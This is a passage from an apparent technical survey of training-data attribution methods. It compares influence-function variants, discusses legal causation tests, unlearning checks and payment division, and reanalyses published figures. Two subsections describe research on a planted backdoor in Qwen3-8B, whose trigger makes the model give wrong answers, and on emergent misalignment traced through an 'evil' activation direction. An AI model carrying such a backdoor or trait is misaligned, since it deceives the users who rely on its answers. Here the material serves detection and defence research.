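This points to a shift in the zero point, because random errors around zero would reverse too many pairs. Out of 1,000 candidates, 216 would have opposite signs under the two methods. If random errors split these evenly, 108 would be positive under removal and negative under upweighting, and 108 would be the other way round. Each candidate in one group would then swap order with each candidate in the other, reversing 108 × 108 = 11,664 of the 499,500 pairs. Tau could then be at most 0.953. A tau of 0.980 allows only 4,995 reversed pairs, so at least 190 of the 216 candidates must differ in the same direction. This calculation is rough because the published figures are averages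 over queries.

An offset from the penalty would produce such a shift if the researchers divided the remaining losses by the new number of examples after each removal. Every candidate with an upweighting score between zero and the query's average would then change sign. A fifth of the candidates could easily lie in that range if a few examples have large scores, since those pull the average well away from zero while most scores stay close to zero.

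The other rows fit this explanation. Sign agreement falls only from 0.784 to 0.749 between the smallest and largest extra weights, which differ by a factor of 10,000. If the curvature of the loss had caused the conflicting signs, much larger weights should have produced many more of them. Drift from unfinished training isn't a plausible cause either. Removing an example changes the average gradient by about 0.00005 times the example's own gradient, which for most examples is far more than the $10^{-12}$ left over from training.

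Still, the offset is an inference. The paper describes removal only as leaving out the example and retraining, and doesn't specify whether the remaining losses are divided by the old or the new number of examples. The experiment's code would show which. One could also test the inference with the scores alone, by subtracting from each upweighting score the query's average over all 20,000 training examples. If the offset is the cause, sign agreement should then rise almost to 1.

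### The CIFAR-10 network

Li and colleagues repeated the comparisons on a small convolutional network that classifies CIFAR-10 pictures. They trained it for 50 passes through 10,000 examples and scored 500 candidates for each of 500 queries:

| Comparison | Kendall's tau | Overlap of top 5% | Sign agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss and hard margin | 0.944 | 0.954 | 0.966 |
| Loss and logit | 0.501 | 0.693 | 0.746 |
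| Removal and upweighting by 0.001 | −0.052 | 0.096 | 0.051 |
| Removal and upweighting by 0.1 | 0.060 | 0.099 | 0.111 |
| One gradient step and five steps | 0.970 | 0.988 | 0.995 |
| One gradient step and inverse Hessian | 0.058 | 0.283 | 0.529 |

Most rows resemble those for FashionMNIST, but the removal and upweighting rankings are now almost unrelated, even at the smaller weight. Their sign agreement is also surprisingly low, at 0.051. The two lists disagree on 95% of signs, whereas unrelated lists with as many positive as negative scores would disagree on about half.

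A forgotten minus sign can't be the whole explanation, because alone it would reverse the rankings and put tau near −1. An offset from the penalty also seems insufficient, since shifting one list wouldn't by itself make the rankings unrelated.

Drift explains the signs better. The researchers call the removal "local", which suggests that they continued from the trained network, although they don't describe the procedure. A network trained for 50 passes may not have reached a minimum, so further optimisation would change its loss on the query whichever example they removed or upweighted. If the loss falls by about 0.1 each time, the upweighting scores are all close to −0.1 and the removal scores, whose sign must be reversed before the comparison, are all close to +0.1. The researchers must have reversed one set of signs on FashionMNIST, or tau there would have been close to −1. Nearly all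 the signs would then be opposite, as in the experiment. A much larger extra weight should sometimes overcome the drift, and sign agreement does rise, from 0.051 to 0.111.

Drift that is the same for every candidate would not change the rankings, so something else must have. Perhaps the optimiser stopped at a slightly different point each time, and those differences were larger than the effect of one example. Both parts of this explanation are inferences. Repeating the comparison with Wei and colleagues' correction for drift would test it.

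Until someone does so, the near-zero tau is weak evidence that removal and upweighting measure different things in a neural network, since the experiment may have estimated both imprecisely. The comparisons between behaviour measures are more reliable because they use one gradient step on the chosen example, which avoids drift from further training on the other data.

### Twelve methods on language models

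With language models, exact references are usually too expensive, so researchers often compare methods with one another. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, published the broadest comparison of this kind in November 2026. They fine-tuned seven models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on each of five tasks: general instructions, mathematics, code, reading comprehension and tracing facts. For each of the 35 resulting models, they scored 1,000 random training documents with 12 methods from four families:

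- **Gradients:** products of raw gradients, of gradients scaled to unit length, of gradients adjusted for the Adam optimiser, and of gradients adjusted with an approximate Hessian.
- **Internal states:** two summaries of the model's last layer and one of its attention patterns.
- **Embeddings:** similarity according to two separate models that turn texts into vectors.
- **Word overlap:** three measures, including BM25, a standard formula in search engines.

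Agreement between families was consistently low across models and tasks. The researchers read the nearest neighbours of sample documents to look for a possible reason. BM25 often matched documents that shared a prompt template. Some of the other methods grouped refusals of unsafe requests with statements about the model's knowledge cut-off date, although the two have no topic in common. Using BM25 instead of gradients would therefore probably turn up different documents.

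Within the gradient family, the Hessian-adjusted scores had a negligible rank correlation with the plainer gradient scores, yet the plainer scores predicted well which of two documents the Hessian-adjusted scores would rank higher. For each query, Schoenegger and Roth drew 2,000 random pairs of documents, fitted a logistic regression on 80% of them, and checked its accuracy on the rest. The regression used the difference between two documents' scores under one method to predict which document the other method would rank higher. Accuracy was consistently above 0.75 only within families. Across families, only pairings of word overlap with embeddings exceeded 0.65.

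They conclude that two methods can agree on the relative importance of documents without agreeing on the full ranking. But their regression has one weight and no intercept, and the weight can be negative. In effect, for each query it either keeps the first method's order for all pairs or reverses it for all pairs. If tau is 0.5, keeping the order is right for 75% of the pairs. If tau is −0.5, reversing it is also right for 75%. Leaving ties and sampling error aside,

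$$\text{accuracy} \;=\; \frac{1 + |\tau|}{2}$$

so the test can't tell agreement from a reversed ranking. An investigator who used the first method as a substitute could end up with the other method's lowest-ranked documents.

The formula also suggests another explanation. The pairs are drawn at random from all the documents, so high accuracy for a single query means a strong rank correlation, either positive or negative. If the correlations average out near zero, the order is probably the same for some queries and reversed for others. The minus sign in the formula for the Hessian-adjusted score could cause reversals, since the other methods use plain products. This is also inference, and it is incomplete, because a minus sign alone would reverse the order for every query and make the average clearly negative. Publishing the fitted weights, or tau for each query, would show what happened.

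The study includes no retrained models for comparison, so its results can't show which family is right or whether two families estimate the same quantity. They are good evidence that a low-compute method from one family is a poor substitute for a method from another.

### Settling a disagreement with a reference

Finding the cause of a disagreement between two methods requires the exact score under each method's own definition, at least for a sample of examples. The difference between a method's score and its exact score is approximation error, while the difference between the two exact scores comes from the methods' different definitions.

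For influence functions and single removals, Bae and colleagues largely separated error from differences in the question being asked, and found that the mismatch between questions was the main problem. This is consistent with the gains from better curvature estimates, because the experiments differed. Bae and colleagues removed one example at a time and retrained once, while the tests of better curvature estimates removed half the data and averaged over seeds, which makes the effects larger and the noise smaller. Better estimates clearly help in those tests, but ASTRA's 0.5 to 0.6 is still far from 1.

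For methods that follow the training run, the right reference is the same run without the example. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) uses this reference to test a method that follows AdamW, a common optimiser. For each of 4,992 training examples per setting, it compares the predicted change in the parameters with the actual change when the example is left out of that run. The starting point and data order stay the same, so they can't explain a poor match.

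A reference should test more than the ranking. *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals* (2026) includes a formula that separates three kinds of misfit:

$$R^2 \;=\; \rho^2 - (a-\rho)^2 - b^2$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between predicted and true changes, $a$ is the spread of the predictions divided by the spread of the true changes, and $b$ is the difference between their averages, in units of the true spread. An offset affects only $b$. For the four training numbers 1, 3, 5 and 7, the upweighting scores are the mixture scores plus 1. The correlation and the ratio of spreads are both 1, but $b^2$ is 0.8, so $R^2$ is only 0.2 even though the rank correlation is perfect.

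The reference must also include every effect that the question covers. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* is about systems whose behaviour changes the data they later learn from. If the forum post changes what a chatbot says, and the developer then trains the chatbot on users' replies, removing the post also changes those replies. Retraining without the post but on the recorded replies leaves out this effect, and using a more accurate Hessian can't correct the omission.

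For a large chatbot, the compute required limits which disagreements anyone can settle. The investigator could approximate the PBRF for a few documents by optimising the finished model, but measuring the effect of removing them would mean repeating the whole training run, probably many times. If two methods disagree about what retraining would do, the investigator may have to test them on a smaller model, and the answer might not carry over to the large one.

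## Whether the highest-scoring examples are responsible for the behaviour

Researchers can also test scores in small experiments where they know what caused a behaviour. They plant the cause in the training data, or remove every sentence that shows a certain pattern, and then check whether the right examples get the highest scores.

A content test checks whether the top-ranked examples contain what the behaviour seems to need. A removal test deletes them, retrains the model and checks whether the behaviour goes away. The forum post would pass a content test because its author took antibiotics and felt better, while the pneumonia leaflet would probably fail because it isn't about flu. Yet the leaflet may have taught the chatbot to link antibiotics with coughs and fever, and the post may have taught it nothing that a hundred other posts hadn't. A removal test might show whether this happened,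 but reading the documents can't.

### Training with and without a grammatical pattern

In a controlled content test published in November 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues trained GPT-2-type models on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. For each of four grammatical patterns, they trained one model on all the text and another on the text without the sentences that showed the pattern. Each test item was a pair such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself", and a model passed if it gave the correct sentence the higher probability. They kept the items that the full model passed and the filtered model failed, because the full model's success on those items probably came from the removed sentences.

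They then scored 5 million training sentences by how much more each one supported the correct sentence than the incorrect one. Precision at 10 is the share of the ten highest-scoring sentences that show the pattern. For the largest model it was:

| Pattern | Test items | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "there are all cars" | 69 | 77% | 78% | 86% |
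| Words like "anymore", which need a negation or a question | 33 | 35% | 45% | 51% |
| Word order in "which" questions | 191 | 37% | 15% | 50% |
| Reflexives such as "himself" | 354 | 12% | 20% | 30% |

They also tested facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, and counted a sentence as a hit only if it named both places. Precision was at most 35% for the model in the table and 26% for a model trained on Wikipedia.

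BM25, the word-matching formula, scored 100% on reflexives, far above every influence method. It matched the best influence method on the "which" questions and did worse on the rest. Its perfect score is weak evidence about what the model learned. The two sentences in a reflexive pair differ in one word, so the other words largely cancel and the sentences containing "himself" rank highest. Sindlinger and colleagues had identified reflexive sentences by the same word forms, so these sentences were almost guaranteed to count as hits. BM25 also doesn't use the model, so it would give the same ranking for a model that had not trained on any of the sentences. High precision alone therefore can't show that the top examples were responsible for the behaviour.

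A low precision is also hard to interpret, partly because some test items may have been traced to the wrong source. Filtering out reflexives turned 354 passes into failures, but accuracy on the 1,000 pairs fell only from 75.0% to 49.9%, a net loss of 251, so about 103 pairs must have changed from failure to pass. For the Wikipedia facts, the model lost 261 and must have gained about 158. Sindlinger and colleagues explain some of these gains by the loss of competing answers. With Warsaw gone, for instance, Prague can become the top answer for the capital of the Czech Republic. But they trained only one model of each kind and shuffled the data separately, so chance probably caused some changes in both directions, and no method could trace a chance failure to the removed sentences.

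### Sentences that help without showing the pattern

Most of the top-ranked sentences without the grammatical pattern were still related to it. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive, but a model may learn from it that "boy" goes with "his" and so with "himself". For the Wikipedia facts, 66% of K-FAC's top ten named only one of the two places, and 19% named both. About 22% were fragments without a main verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." These look more like a fault of the method, and Sindlinger and colleagues attribute them to scaling gradients to unit length, which gives a single mention in a very short text a lot of weight.

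Checking whether the related sentences really help takes a removal test, which Sindlinger and colleagues didn't run. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran one. They trained small language models on about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and scored every sentence for its effect on 15 grammatical patterns. For each pattern, they selected the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences that didn't show it, about 2.5% of the data. They then retrained without those sentences, keeping the same starting parameters and data order, and tested the new model on pairs that weren't used in the scoring.

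For all 15 patterns in each of five models, accuracy fell further than it did after removing random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. The extra fall ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. The effect was also specific to the pattern, since removing a pattern's own 60,000 sentences lowered accuracy on that pattern by a median of 11.4 points, while removing another pattern's sentences lowered it by only 0.3.

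A content test would have counted all of these sentences as misses. Sentences that showed the pattern made up at most 34.1% of the top 60,000 in the full ranking, and under 19% for 14 of the 15 patterns. Scores can therefore have low precision at 10 and still identify sentences the model depends on.

For the five patterns with enough examples, Dai and colleagues also removed 60,000 sentences that directly showed the pattern, and this lowered accuracy less than removing the indirect sentences did. But they chose the indirect sentences by score and the direct ones at random, so the result doesn't show that indirect evidence matters more in general. The largest falls in accuracy also came on patterns that the full models had hardly learned, where a small change may flip many answers.

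### A planted backdoor

Li and colleagues ran both kinds of test on the same model. They planted a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave when its input contains a secret trigger. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on 5,000 multiple-choice science questions. In 500 of these, the question belonged to a "Review Set", a note said that a "calibration protocol" was active, and the response ended with a wrong answer. Another 500 had the same note but belonged to a "Practice Set" and kept the right answer. The model learned to respond to the combination of the Review Set and the note. It gave the planted wrong answer to 80.9% of new questions with both, and answered about 94% correctly when either was missing.

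The researchers then scored all 5,000 examples with several methods and behaviour measures. They measured detection by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is 1 if all the poisoned examples come first and about 0.1 for a random order, since a tenth of the examples were poisoned. Finally, they removed the 500 highest-scoring examples and retrained:

| Method and behaviour measure | AUPRC | Poisoned examples removed | Attack success after retraining |
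|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn, logit of the wrong answer | 0.872 | 84.3% | 5.3% |
| TracIn, margin of the wrong answer | 0.782 | 74.7% | 5.1% |
| TracIn, loss on the whole response | 0.481 | 50.3% | 56.3% |
| TracIn, loss on the explanation | 0.104 | 11.3% | 79.5% |
| Gradient similarity, logit of the wrong answer | 0.221 | 22.3% | 79.5% |
| Random choice | 0.105 | 10.5% | 80.9% |
| All 500 poisoned examples | – | 100% | 5.0% |

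TracIn multiplies the gradients of the query and the training example at several saved stages of training and adds up the products. When the answer's logit was the measure of behaviour, removing the 10% of training examples with the highest TracIn scores weakened the attack almost as much as removing every poisoned example, and accuracy on ordinary questions changed little. Removing 500 clean examples left the attack's success rate at 80.5%, so the smaller data set doesn't explain the effect. This is strong evidence that the top-ranked group was responsible for the behaviour.

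Removing the top 500 examples and retraining gives much weaker evidence about any one score than about the group. If someone shuffled the scores within the top 500, the same examples would be removed and the retrained model would be the same. The effects of individual examples also don't add up. Removing all the poisoned examples cuts the attack's success by 76 points, so if each contributed equally, removing 22.3% of them should cut it by 17. Removing the examples ranked highest by gradient similarity took out that share, but success fell by only 1.4 points. Removing those ranked highest by TracIn with the margin left about 126 poisoned examples in the data, and the attack still failed. The backdoor seems to need a certain number of examples and to gain little from more. With 500 of them present, each one's exact leave-one-out score is probably close to zero.

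Testing sums of scores on random subsets, as the LDS does, wouldn't fill this gap. A random half of the data would usually contain between 230 and 270 of the 500 poisoned examples, so the attack's success might hardly differ between subsets. A finer test of the scores would remove groups with different numbers of poisoned examples and show which removals make the attack fail.

Retraining only once can be misleading. When LESS used the loss on the whole response, its top 500 contained 11.3% of the poisoned examples, hardly more than a random choice would. Yet after retraining, the attack's success fell to 62.0% on average, with a spread of 29 points over three seeds. One of the three models probably failed by chance to learn the backdoor. Someone who had retrained only with that seed would have concluded that the method had found the cause.

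### What the behaviour measure brings to the top

The four TracIn rows in the table use the same model, training data and method and differ only in the behaviour measure, but their AUPRC ranges from 0.104 to 0.872. Each response in this data is an explanation followed by a letter, and the poisoned ones change only the letter. In a 50-token response, the letter gets 2% of the weight in the average loss, so a score based on that loss mostly concerns the explanation. Li and colleagues had already found in controlled experiments that loss and logit give different exact rankings, and here the difference determined whether removal stopped the attack.

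The best measure depends on the kind of error one is looking for. In another experiment, the researchers gave some training examples a wrong answer and others an explanation that belonged to a different question. Measures based on the answer found the wrong answers with an AUPRC between 0.64 and 0.94, compared with 0.11 to 0.13 for the loss on the explanation. The loss on the explanation was better for finding mismatched explanations, with gradient similarity reaching 0.596 using that loss and 0.242 using the answer's margin.

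The query must also match the behaviour. If the query has both marks but the measure is the logit of the *right* answer, TracIn's AUPRC drops from 0.872 to 0.061, below chance. The poisoned examples make the right answer less likely, so they presumably rank at the bottom. With the wrong answer's logit but no note in the question, the AUPRC is 0.308.

No measure was best in every test. In a search for mislabelled pictures, using the logit instead of the loss raised TracIn's AUPRC from 0.349 to 0.602 but lowered that of LiSSA, an influence-function method, from 0.535 to 0.421. The backdoor result held for Gemma-2-9B, where TracIn with the answer's logit reached 0.855, but only partly for Llama-3.1-8B, where it reached 0.464 and a plain comparison of the model's internal states reached 0.626. Llama had also learned the backdoor less well, with an attack success rate of 49%.

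The investigator can use the log-probability of the words that recommend antibiotics, instead of the loss on a whole reply that may be mostly polite filler. But some behaviours aren't tied to particular words. In *Concept Influence*, published in February 2026, researchers measured such behaviours inside the network. They took a direction $v$ in the model's internal activations that represents a trait, such as being "evil", and defined

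$$B(q,\theta) \;=\; v^\top a(q,\theta)$$

where $a(q,\theta)$ is the list of activations that the query produces in one layer. The rest of the influence function stays the same.

They tested this on emergent misalignment, in which training on bad examples in one narrow field makes a model behave badly in others. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four data sets: slanted opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and faulty mathematics. Half of each data set was harmless. Another language model rated the answers for evil on a scale from 0 to 100. Removing the highest-scoring examples lowered the rating on every data set, and concept-based scores worked better than loss-based ones. Training on only the top 10–20% of examples could make the model more evil than training on everything. For insecure code, training on the full data set gave a rating near 1, and training on only the top examples gave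 a rating about ten times as high.

On three of the four data sets, the concept-based and loss-based scores correlated at only 0.37 to 0.45, although both used the same kind of influence function. The top examples also differed in content. For a question about taking revenge, the examples with the highest loss-based scores were about legal terms, tax relief and food, which matched details of the model's answer. Those with the highest concept-based scores were about criminality, conspiracy theories and historical oppression.

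### A filter can work without measuring influence

The researchers also tried a much simpler score, the vector filter, which measures how strongly a training example activates the direction $v$ in the model before fine-tuning. It doesn't estimate what training on the example would do. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with the filter and 1,170 seconds with the concept-based influence function, not counting the time to compute the curvature. The filter sometimes failed when the training data were only distantly related to the trait, as with the faulty mathematics, but it was competitive with the influence functions on other data.

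The vector filter did best on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that people wrote for training chatbots. Fine-tuning on the whole collection raised a model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its evil rating from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that the filter rated safest gave the same instruction score with an evil rating of 0.8. Part of that improvement may come from training on less data, which would leave the model closer to its starting rating. A method can also pick a useful group to remove without computing anything like a counterfactual, so success in a removal test doesn't show that its scores accurately estimate counterfactual effects.

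### When nobody planted the cause

Planted examples are a favourable case for removal, because almost nothing else in the data teaches the behaviour. The biosecurity test by Quirke and colleagues is closer to an ordinary investigation. The model first trained on data that developers had filtered to remove dangerous biology, then on 130 million tokens mostly about biosecurity. Nobody had labelled the responsible tokens, and MAGIC selected the 10% to remove, about 13 million tokens.

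The loss rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random deletion, so the high-scoring tokens matter far more than average. The effect is still modest. If the loss is the average negative log-probability of the right answers, this rise multiplies their typical probability by $e^{-0.062}$, or about 0.94. The model kept most of its knowledge, which is plausible when the remaining 117 million tokens cover the same subject.

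Luo and colleagues found even less evidence that the highest-scoring examples are responsible for the behaviour. They studied abstention, in which a model declines to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They scored the fine-tuning data of four language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and selected the 2.5% that most supported abstention and the 2.5% that most opposed it. Then they retrained the models after deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight, keeping the data order fixed. The effects were weak and inconsistent, and some were the opposite of those predicted. Other weights didn't produce a consistent pattern either.

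Replacing the responses in the same examples had large effects. Models abstained more often when the new responses declined to answer and less often when they didn't. Rewriting randomly chosen examples had a much smaller effect. Luo and colleagues conclude that influence scores can find examples with leverage that reweighting doesn't reveal. This is useful to a developer who wants to change a model, but it doesn't show that the original responses were responsible for the original behaviour, because the rewritten ones teach something new. High-scoring examples tend to contain questions like the query, so rewriting their responses is a good way to teach the model a different behaviour, whatever the original responses taught.

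The weak effect of deletion has at least two explanations. The scores may be wrong, or many other examples may also teach abstention, and enough of them remain after deleting 2.5% of the data. Yu and colleagues report that attribution methods perform worse when there is redundancy, so both explanations would be more likely when many examples teach the same behaviour.

The investigator may face the same ambiguity if the chatbot still recommends antibiotics for flu after the top-ranked documents are deleted. The investigator can then delete larger and larger groups from the top of the ranking, and compare each result with random deletions of the same size over several seeds. If the wrong answer disappears after far fewer deletions from the top than at random, the top-ranked documents include some that sustain it. If both kinds of deletion work equally well, the scores haven't helped, however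 relevant the top documents look.

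## Which definition answers which accountability question

An investigator who deletes larger and larger groups of documents wants to know what sustains the chatbot's wrong answer about antibiotics. People who want to hold someone accountable for that answer may have other questions, and each calls for its own comparison:

| Question | Definition | What would check the score |
|---|---|---|
| Would the chatbot have given this answer without this source's data? | Removal of everything the source supplied | Retraining without it, averaged over training runs |
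| What is the present chatbot most sensitive to? | Upweighting | Training the finished chatbot further, with and without the document |
| What would a different data policy have produced? | Mixture perturbation | Retraining on the other mixture with the same budget |
| Can the developer take the contribution out now? | Unlearning perturbation | Retraining without the data |
| How should a payment be divided? | None of the four | No experiment, because the rule of division is a choice |

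### Removal and the but-for test

Courts usually start with the but-for test, under which an act caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without the act. Removal applies the same test to training data. The removal should cover everything a party supplied, since a forum that contributed 400 posts is responsible for all of them.

Averaging over training runs may not show whether the data caused a particular chatbot's wrong answer. Courts face the same problem in cases about chemicals and disease. Suppose 90 of 100 chatbots trained with the forum's data give the wrong answer, and 60 of 100 trained without it do. If the forum's data never prevent the wrong answer, they made the difference for 30 of the 90 chatbots, so the chance that they did for the chatbot in court is one third. That falls short of "more likely than not", the usual standard in civil cases, even though the data raised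 the rate of wrong answers by half. A developer who kept the starting parameters and the data order could instead repeat that chatbot's training run without the forum's data.

Copyright law mostly asks whether an output is substantially similar to a protected work. *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (Liang and Lu, 2026) proposes asking whether the output could have been generated without that work in the training data. The paper argues that this question has a clear meaning and that retraining could in principle settle a dispute. When retraining is too expensive, a court could check whether other models that never trained on the work produce similar outputs. If they do, the work probably wasn't essential to the output.

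One of the paper's examples is a generator that can produce anything between its training examples. Trained on the numbers 1, 2 and 6, it can produce any number from 1 to 6. Without the 6 it can't produce anything above 2, so every output above 2 infringes on the 6. Without the 1 it can't produce anything below 2, so every output below 2 infringes on the 1. Only the output 2 infringes on nothing. If someone publishes the output 5 and the next model trains on it too, that model can produce numbers up to 5 even without the 6, so outputs from 2 to 5 no longer infringe on anything.

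Liang and Lu prove that adding an infringing output to the training data always enlarges the set of outputs that nobody can claim, so a published imitation can weaken the protection of the work it imitates. Owners can regain some protection by acting together. If the 5 and the 6 belong to one author, removing both leaves only outputs from 1 to 2, so the author has a claim on everything above 2. This generator either can or cannot produce an output, whereas a chatbot gives every text some probability. A court would therefore also have to decide how far the probability must fall for an owner to have a claim.

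Dependence on single works may also fade as the training data grow. Liang and Lu prove that it vanishes in their model if new works rarely differ much from old ones, but that it can persist in fields with regular breakthroughs. Dai and Gifford tested this on image generators in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable* (2026). They built each generator from separately trained parts, so they could remove an image's influence by switching off the parts trained on it. For each generated picture, they left out each training image, person or artist in turn, kept the random noise the same, and recorded the largest change.

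Across 24 generators trained on 256 to 162,770 images, the largest change from leaving out training data shrank as the training set grew. Dai and Gifford found the same decline between 256 and 1,024 images when they retrained 1,282 ordinary models from scratch. The decline also appeared when they left out the same proportion of the data each time, so each image's shrinking share of the training set doesn't fully explain it. In a test with black-and-white digits, 14 of 3,731 generated pictures stayed identical in every pixel no matter what they left out.

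The experiments reported in MIT's news article *When AI art has no author* (2026) left out one image, person or artist at a time (or, in one test, one of 96 portions of the data). A picture that survives every such removal may still depend on many parts of the data together, so the article goes too far when it concludes that the connection between output and training data "has disappeared".

### When no single source was needed

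The but-for test fails when an outcome is overdetermined, meaning that it had more causes than it needed. If the forum post and the advice column are each enough to teach the chatbot the wrong answer, removing only one of them would not have prevented the error, so neither author is responsible under the test.

The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed an alternative in 1985, building on work by H. L. A. Hart, Tony Honoré and J. L. Mackie. *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* explains that Wright defined a cause as a *necessary element of a sufficient set* (NESS) of conditions. The post is a sufficient set by itself, and removing it leaves that set empty, so the post is a cause. By the same reasoning, the column is also a cause.

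For training data, let $v(S)$ be 1 if training on the documents in $S$ produces the wrong answer and 0 if it doesn't. Document $k$ passes the test if, for some set $S$ of the other documents that were actually in the training data,

$$v(S) = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad v(S \cup \{k\}) = 1$$

The but-for test checks whether adding a document changes the answer when all the other documents are present. The Shapley value averages the effect of adding the document over every set of the other documents. So if adding a document can never undo the wrong answer, a document passes the NESS test exactly when its Shapley value is above zero.

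Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, report that most scholars consider Wright's account an improvement on Hart and Honoré's. Courts have also moved away from relying on the but-for test alone. In *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd* (2021), the UK Supreme Court considered businesses' claims for losses in the Covid-19 pandemic. Some businesses' policies covered losses from disease near the premises, but insurers argued that the government would have closed the country even if no one nearby had fallen ill. The court treated every case up to the closure as an equal cause of it. It compared the situation to twenty people pushing a bus over a cliff when thirteen or fourteen would have been enough.

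Not everyone welcomes the change. Weigand (2019), in *The Wrongful Demise of But For Causation*, fears that courts will find causation where the defendant's conduct was neither necessary nor sufficient for the harm. A made-up example shows why this matters for training data. Suppose the chatbot gives the wrong answer once the effects of its documents add up to 10:

| Document | Effect | Needed, given all the others? | Passes the NESS test? |
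|---|---|---|---|
| Forum post | 6 | No | Yes |
| Advice column | 6 | No | Yes |
| Pneumonia leaflet | 3.9 | No | Yes |
| Soup recipe | 0.1 | No | Yes |

The total is 16, and no single deletion brings it below 10. The recipe passes the test because the post and the leaflet total only 9.9 without it. In a large data set, almost any document with a slight effect could bring some combination up to the threshold, so nearly everyone's documents may pass. The test is also impractical for millions of documents because there are far too many sets to try.

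Passing the test doesn't make anyone liable. *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes* (Wright, 2021) separates causation from legal responsibility and from the final division of liability. *AUDITA* (2026), which presents an auditing system for groups of AI agents, likewise combines the NESS test with a structure of duty, breach, causation and harm. The forum post's author described a personal experience and probably owed the chatbot's users no duty, but the developer who chose to train on the post might have owed them one.

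### An auditor without access to training

An auditor who has the finished chatbot and the documents but can't repeat the training can use upweighting scores. The auditor can check a few of these scores with the further training that Wei and colleagues propose.

The result describes the chatbot as it was on the day of the audit. *Learned, Then Lost* found that a passage's effect had faded by the end of training, and concludes that an attribution score depends on when it is taken as well as on the measure used. An audit should therefore name the version of the model it examined, and auditors shouldn't take a low score to mean that the source had no effect on earlier versions.

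Disclosure laws give an auditor less than this requires. The EU's AI Act obliges providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on. A summary can reveal that health forums were among the sources, but nobody can compute a gradient from it. The duty to publish also doesn't involve any perturbation, because it covers the contents of the training data rather than their effect on the model. A briefing for the European Parliament (2025) does raise the question of how to determine whether an output is "meaningfully derived" from particular training examples, and describes the relationship as not directly traceable.

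Documents can also affect an answer without being used in training. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes data that determine a model's parameters from data that the model receives as context while answering. If the chatbot found the forum post through a web search during the conversation, the post may have caused the wrong answer even though its training score is zero. To test this, the auditor should repeat the conversation without the post.

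### Comparing data policies

Suppose a government is considering a rule that bars developers from training on health forums without a licence. A developer with a fixed budget would replace the forum data with something else, such as licensed textbooks, and a mixture perturbation includes that replacement.

If the average mixture score for the log-probability of the wrong answer is +0.8 for forums and −0.4 for textbooks, then moving 5% of the data from forums to textbooks should lower that log-probability by about 0.05 × 1.2, or 0.06. If the developer would instead replace the forum data with news stories that have a score of +0.5, the predicted fall is only 0.015. Anyone predicting a policy's effect must therefore state what the developer would have used in place of the excluded data.

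These predictions assume that effects grow in proportion to the change in share. Testing a rule that excluded half of the data would require retraining, at least on a smaller model. Mixture scores also treat the set of available documents as fixed, so they leave out any effect of the rule on what people write and publish.

### Erasure from a finished model

Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, to have an organisation erase their personal data. It doesn't specify what should happen to a model already trained on that data, so it doesn't settle which perturbation to use.

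If the developer unlearns the forum post, the right check is to compare the chatbot with one retrained without the post. Checking only whether the wrong answer has gone is unreliable. If the post was redundant, a chatbot with no trace of it will still recommend antibiotics, and a filter can block the answer without changing the post's influence on the parameters.

General damage to a model is also easy to mistake for forgetting. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2026) points out that an unlearning update changes the model's responses even to data that nobody asked to remove. To correct for this, the paper averages a measure of change over the deleted examples and subtracts the average of the same measure over an equal number of retained examples, which cancels any drift common to both groups.

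In Wu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, a similar subtraction shows that the retrained classifier was 5.2 percentage points less accurate on deleted pictures than on retained ones. The difference was 0.4 points after gradient ascent and 0.8 after SalUn. Gradient ascent reduced accuracy on both deleted and retained pictures, and nearly all of its effect was common to the two, which the difference alone would not show. Wu and colleagues recommend reporting how far each accuracy is from the retrained model's.

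The distance the parameters moved is no substitute for these measurements. *Learned, Then Lost* found that parameters can shift a good deal without a corresponding change in behaviour, and warns against using such shifts to verify unlearning. Even a perfect result would only concern the model from now on, and wouldn't undo any copying the developer did to train it.

### Dividing a payment

Each of the four perturbations yields an effect, but these effects don't determine how to share money. They can add up to more or less than the total, and some are negative. Somebody has to decide how much to share, who counts as a contributor, and what rule to use for dividing the money.

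The Shapley value is one such rule. Deng and colleagues place it in a family of measures that average an example's contribution over subsets of the data but weight those subsets differently. Another member, Data Banzhaf, gives every subset the same weight. Suppose any one of three documents is enough to produce the wrong answer. Each has a Shapley value of one third. Under Banzhaf weighting each gets one quarter, because a document changes the answer only when both of the others are absent, which is true of one of the four subsets of those two documents. The three shares add up to three quarters, so a quarter of the money would remain unassigned.

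The choice of behaviour measure can matter even more. These are the Shapley shares for the four documents whose effects had to reach 10:

| Document | Share if the measure is whether the wrong answer appears | Share if the measure is the summed effect |
|---|---|---|
| Forum post | 33.3% | 37.5% |
| Advice column | 33.3% | 37.5% |
| Pneumonia leaflet | 16.7% | 24.4% |
| Soup recipe | 16.7% | 0.6% |

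Under the yes-or-no measure, the recipe earns as much as the leaflet because it completes as many combinations. Both columns are correct applications of the Shapley formula. The shares also depend on who or what counts as a contributor. If the post and the column are each sufficient alone, their authors get half each. If the post's author then uploads two more copies and the rule pays by document, that author gets three quarters.

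The user may also have supplied much of the output through the prompt. For this reason, *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) argues that extracting a protected work from a model doesn't by itself prove that the model holds a copy. An attribution score is computed for a fixed prompt, so it divides credit only among training examples.

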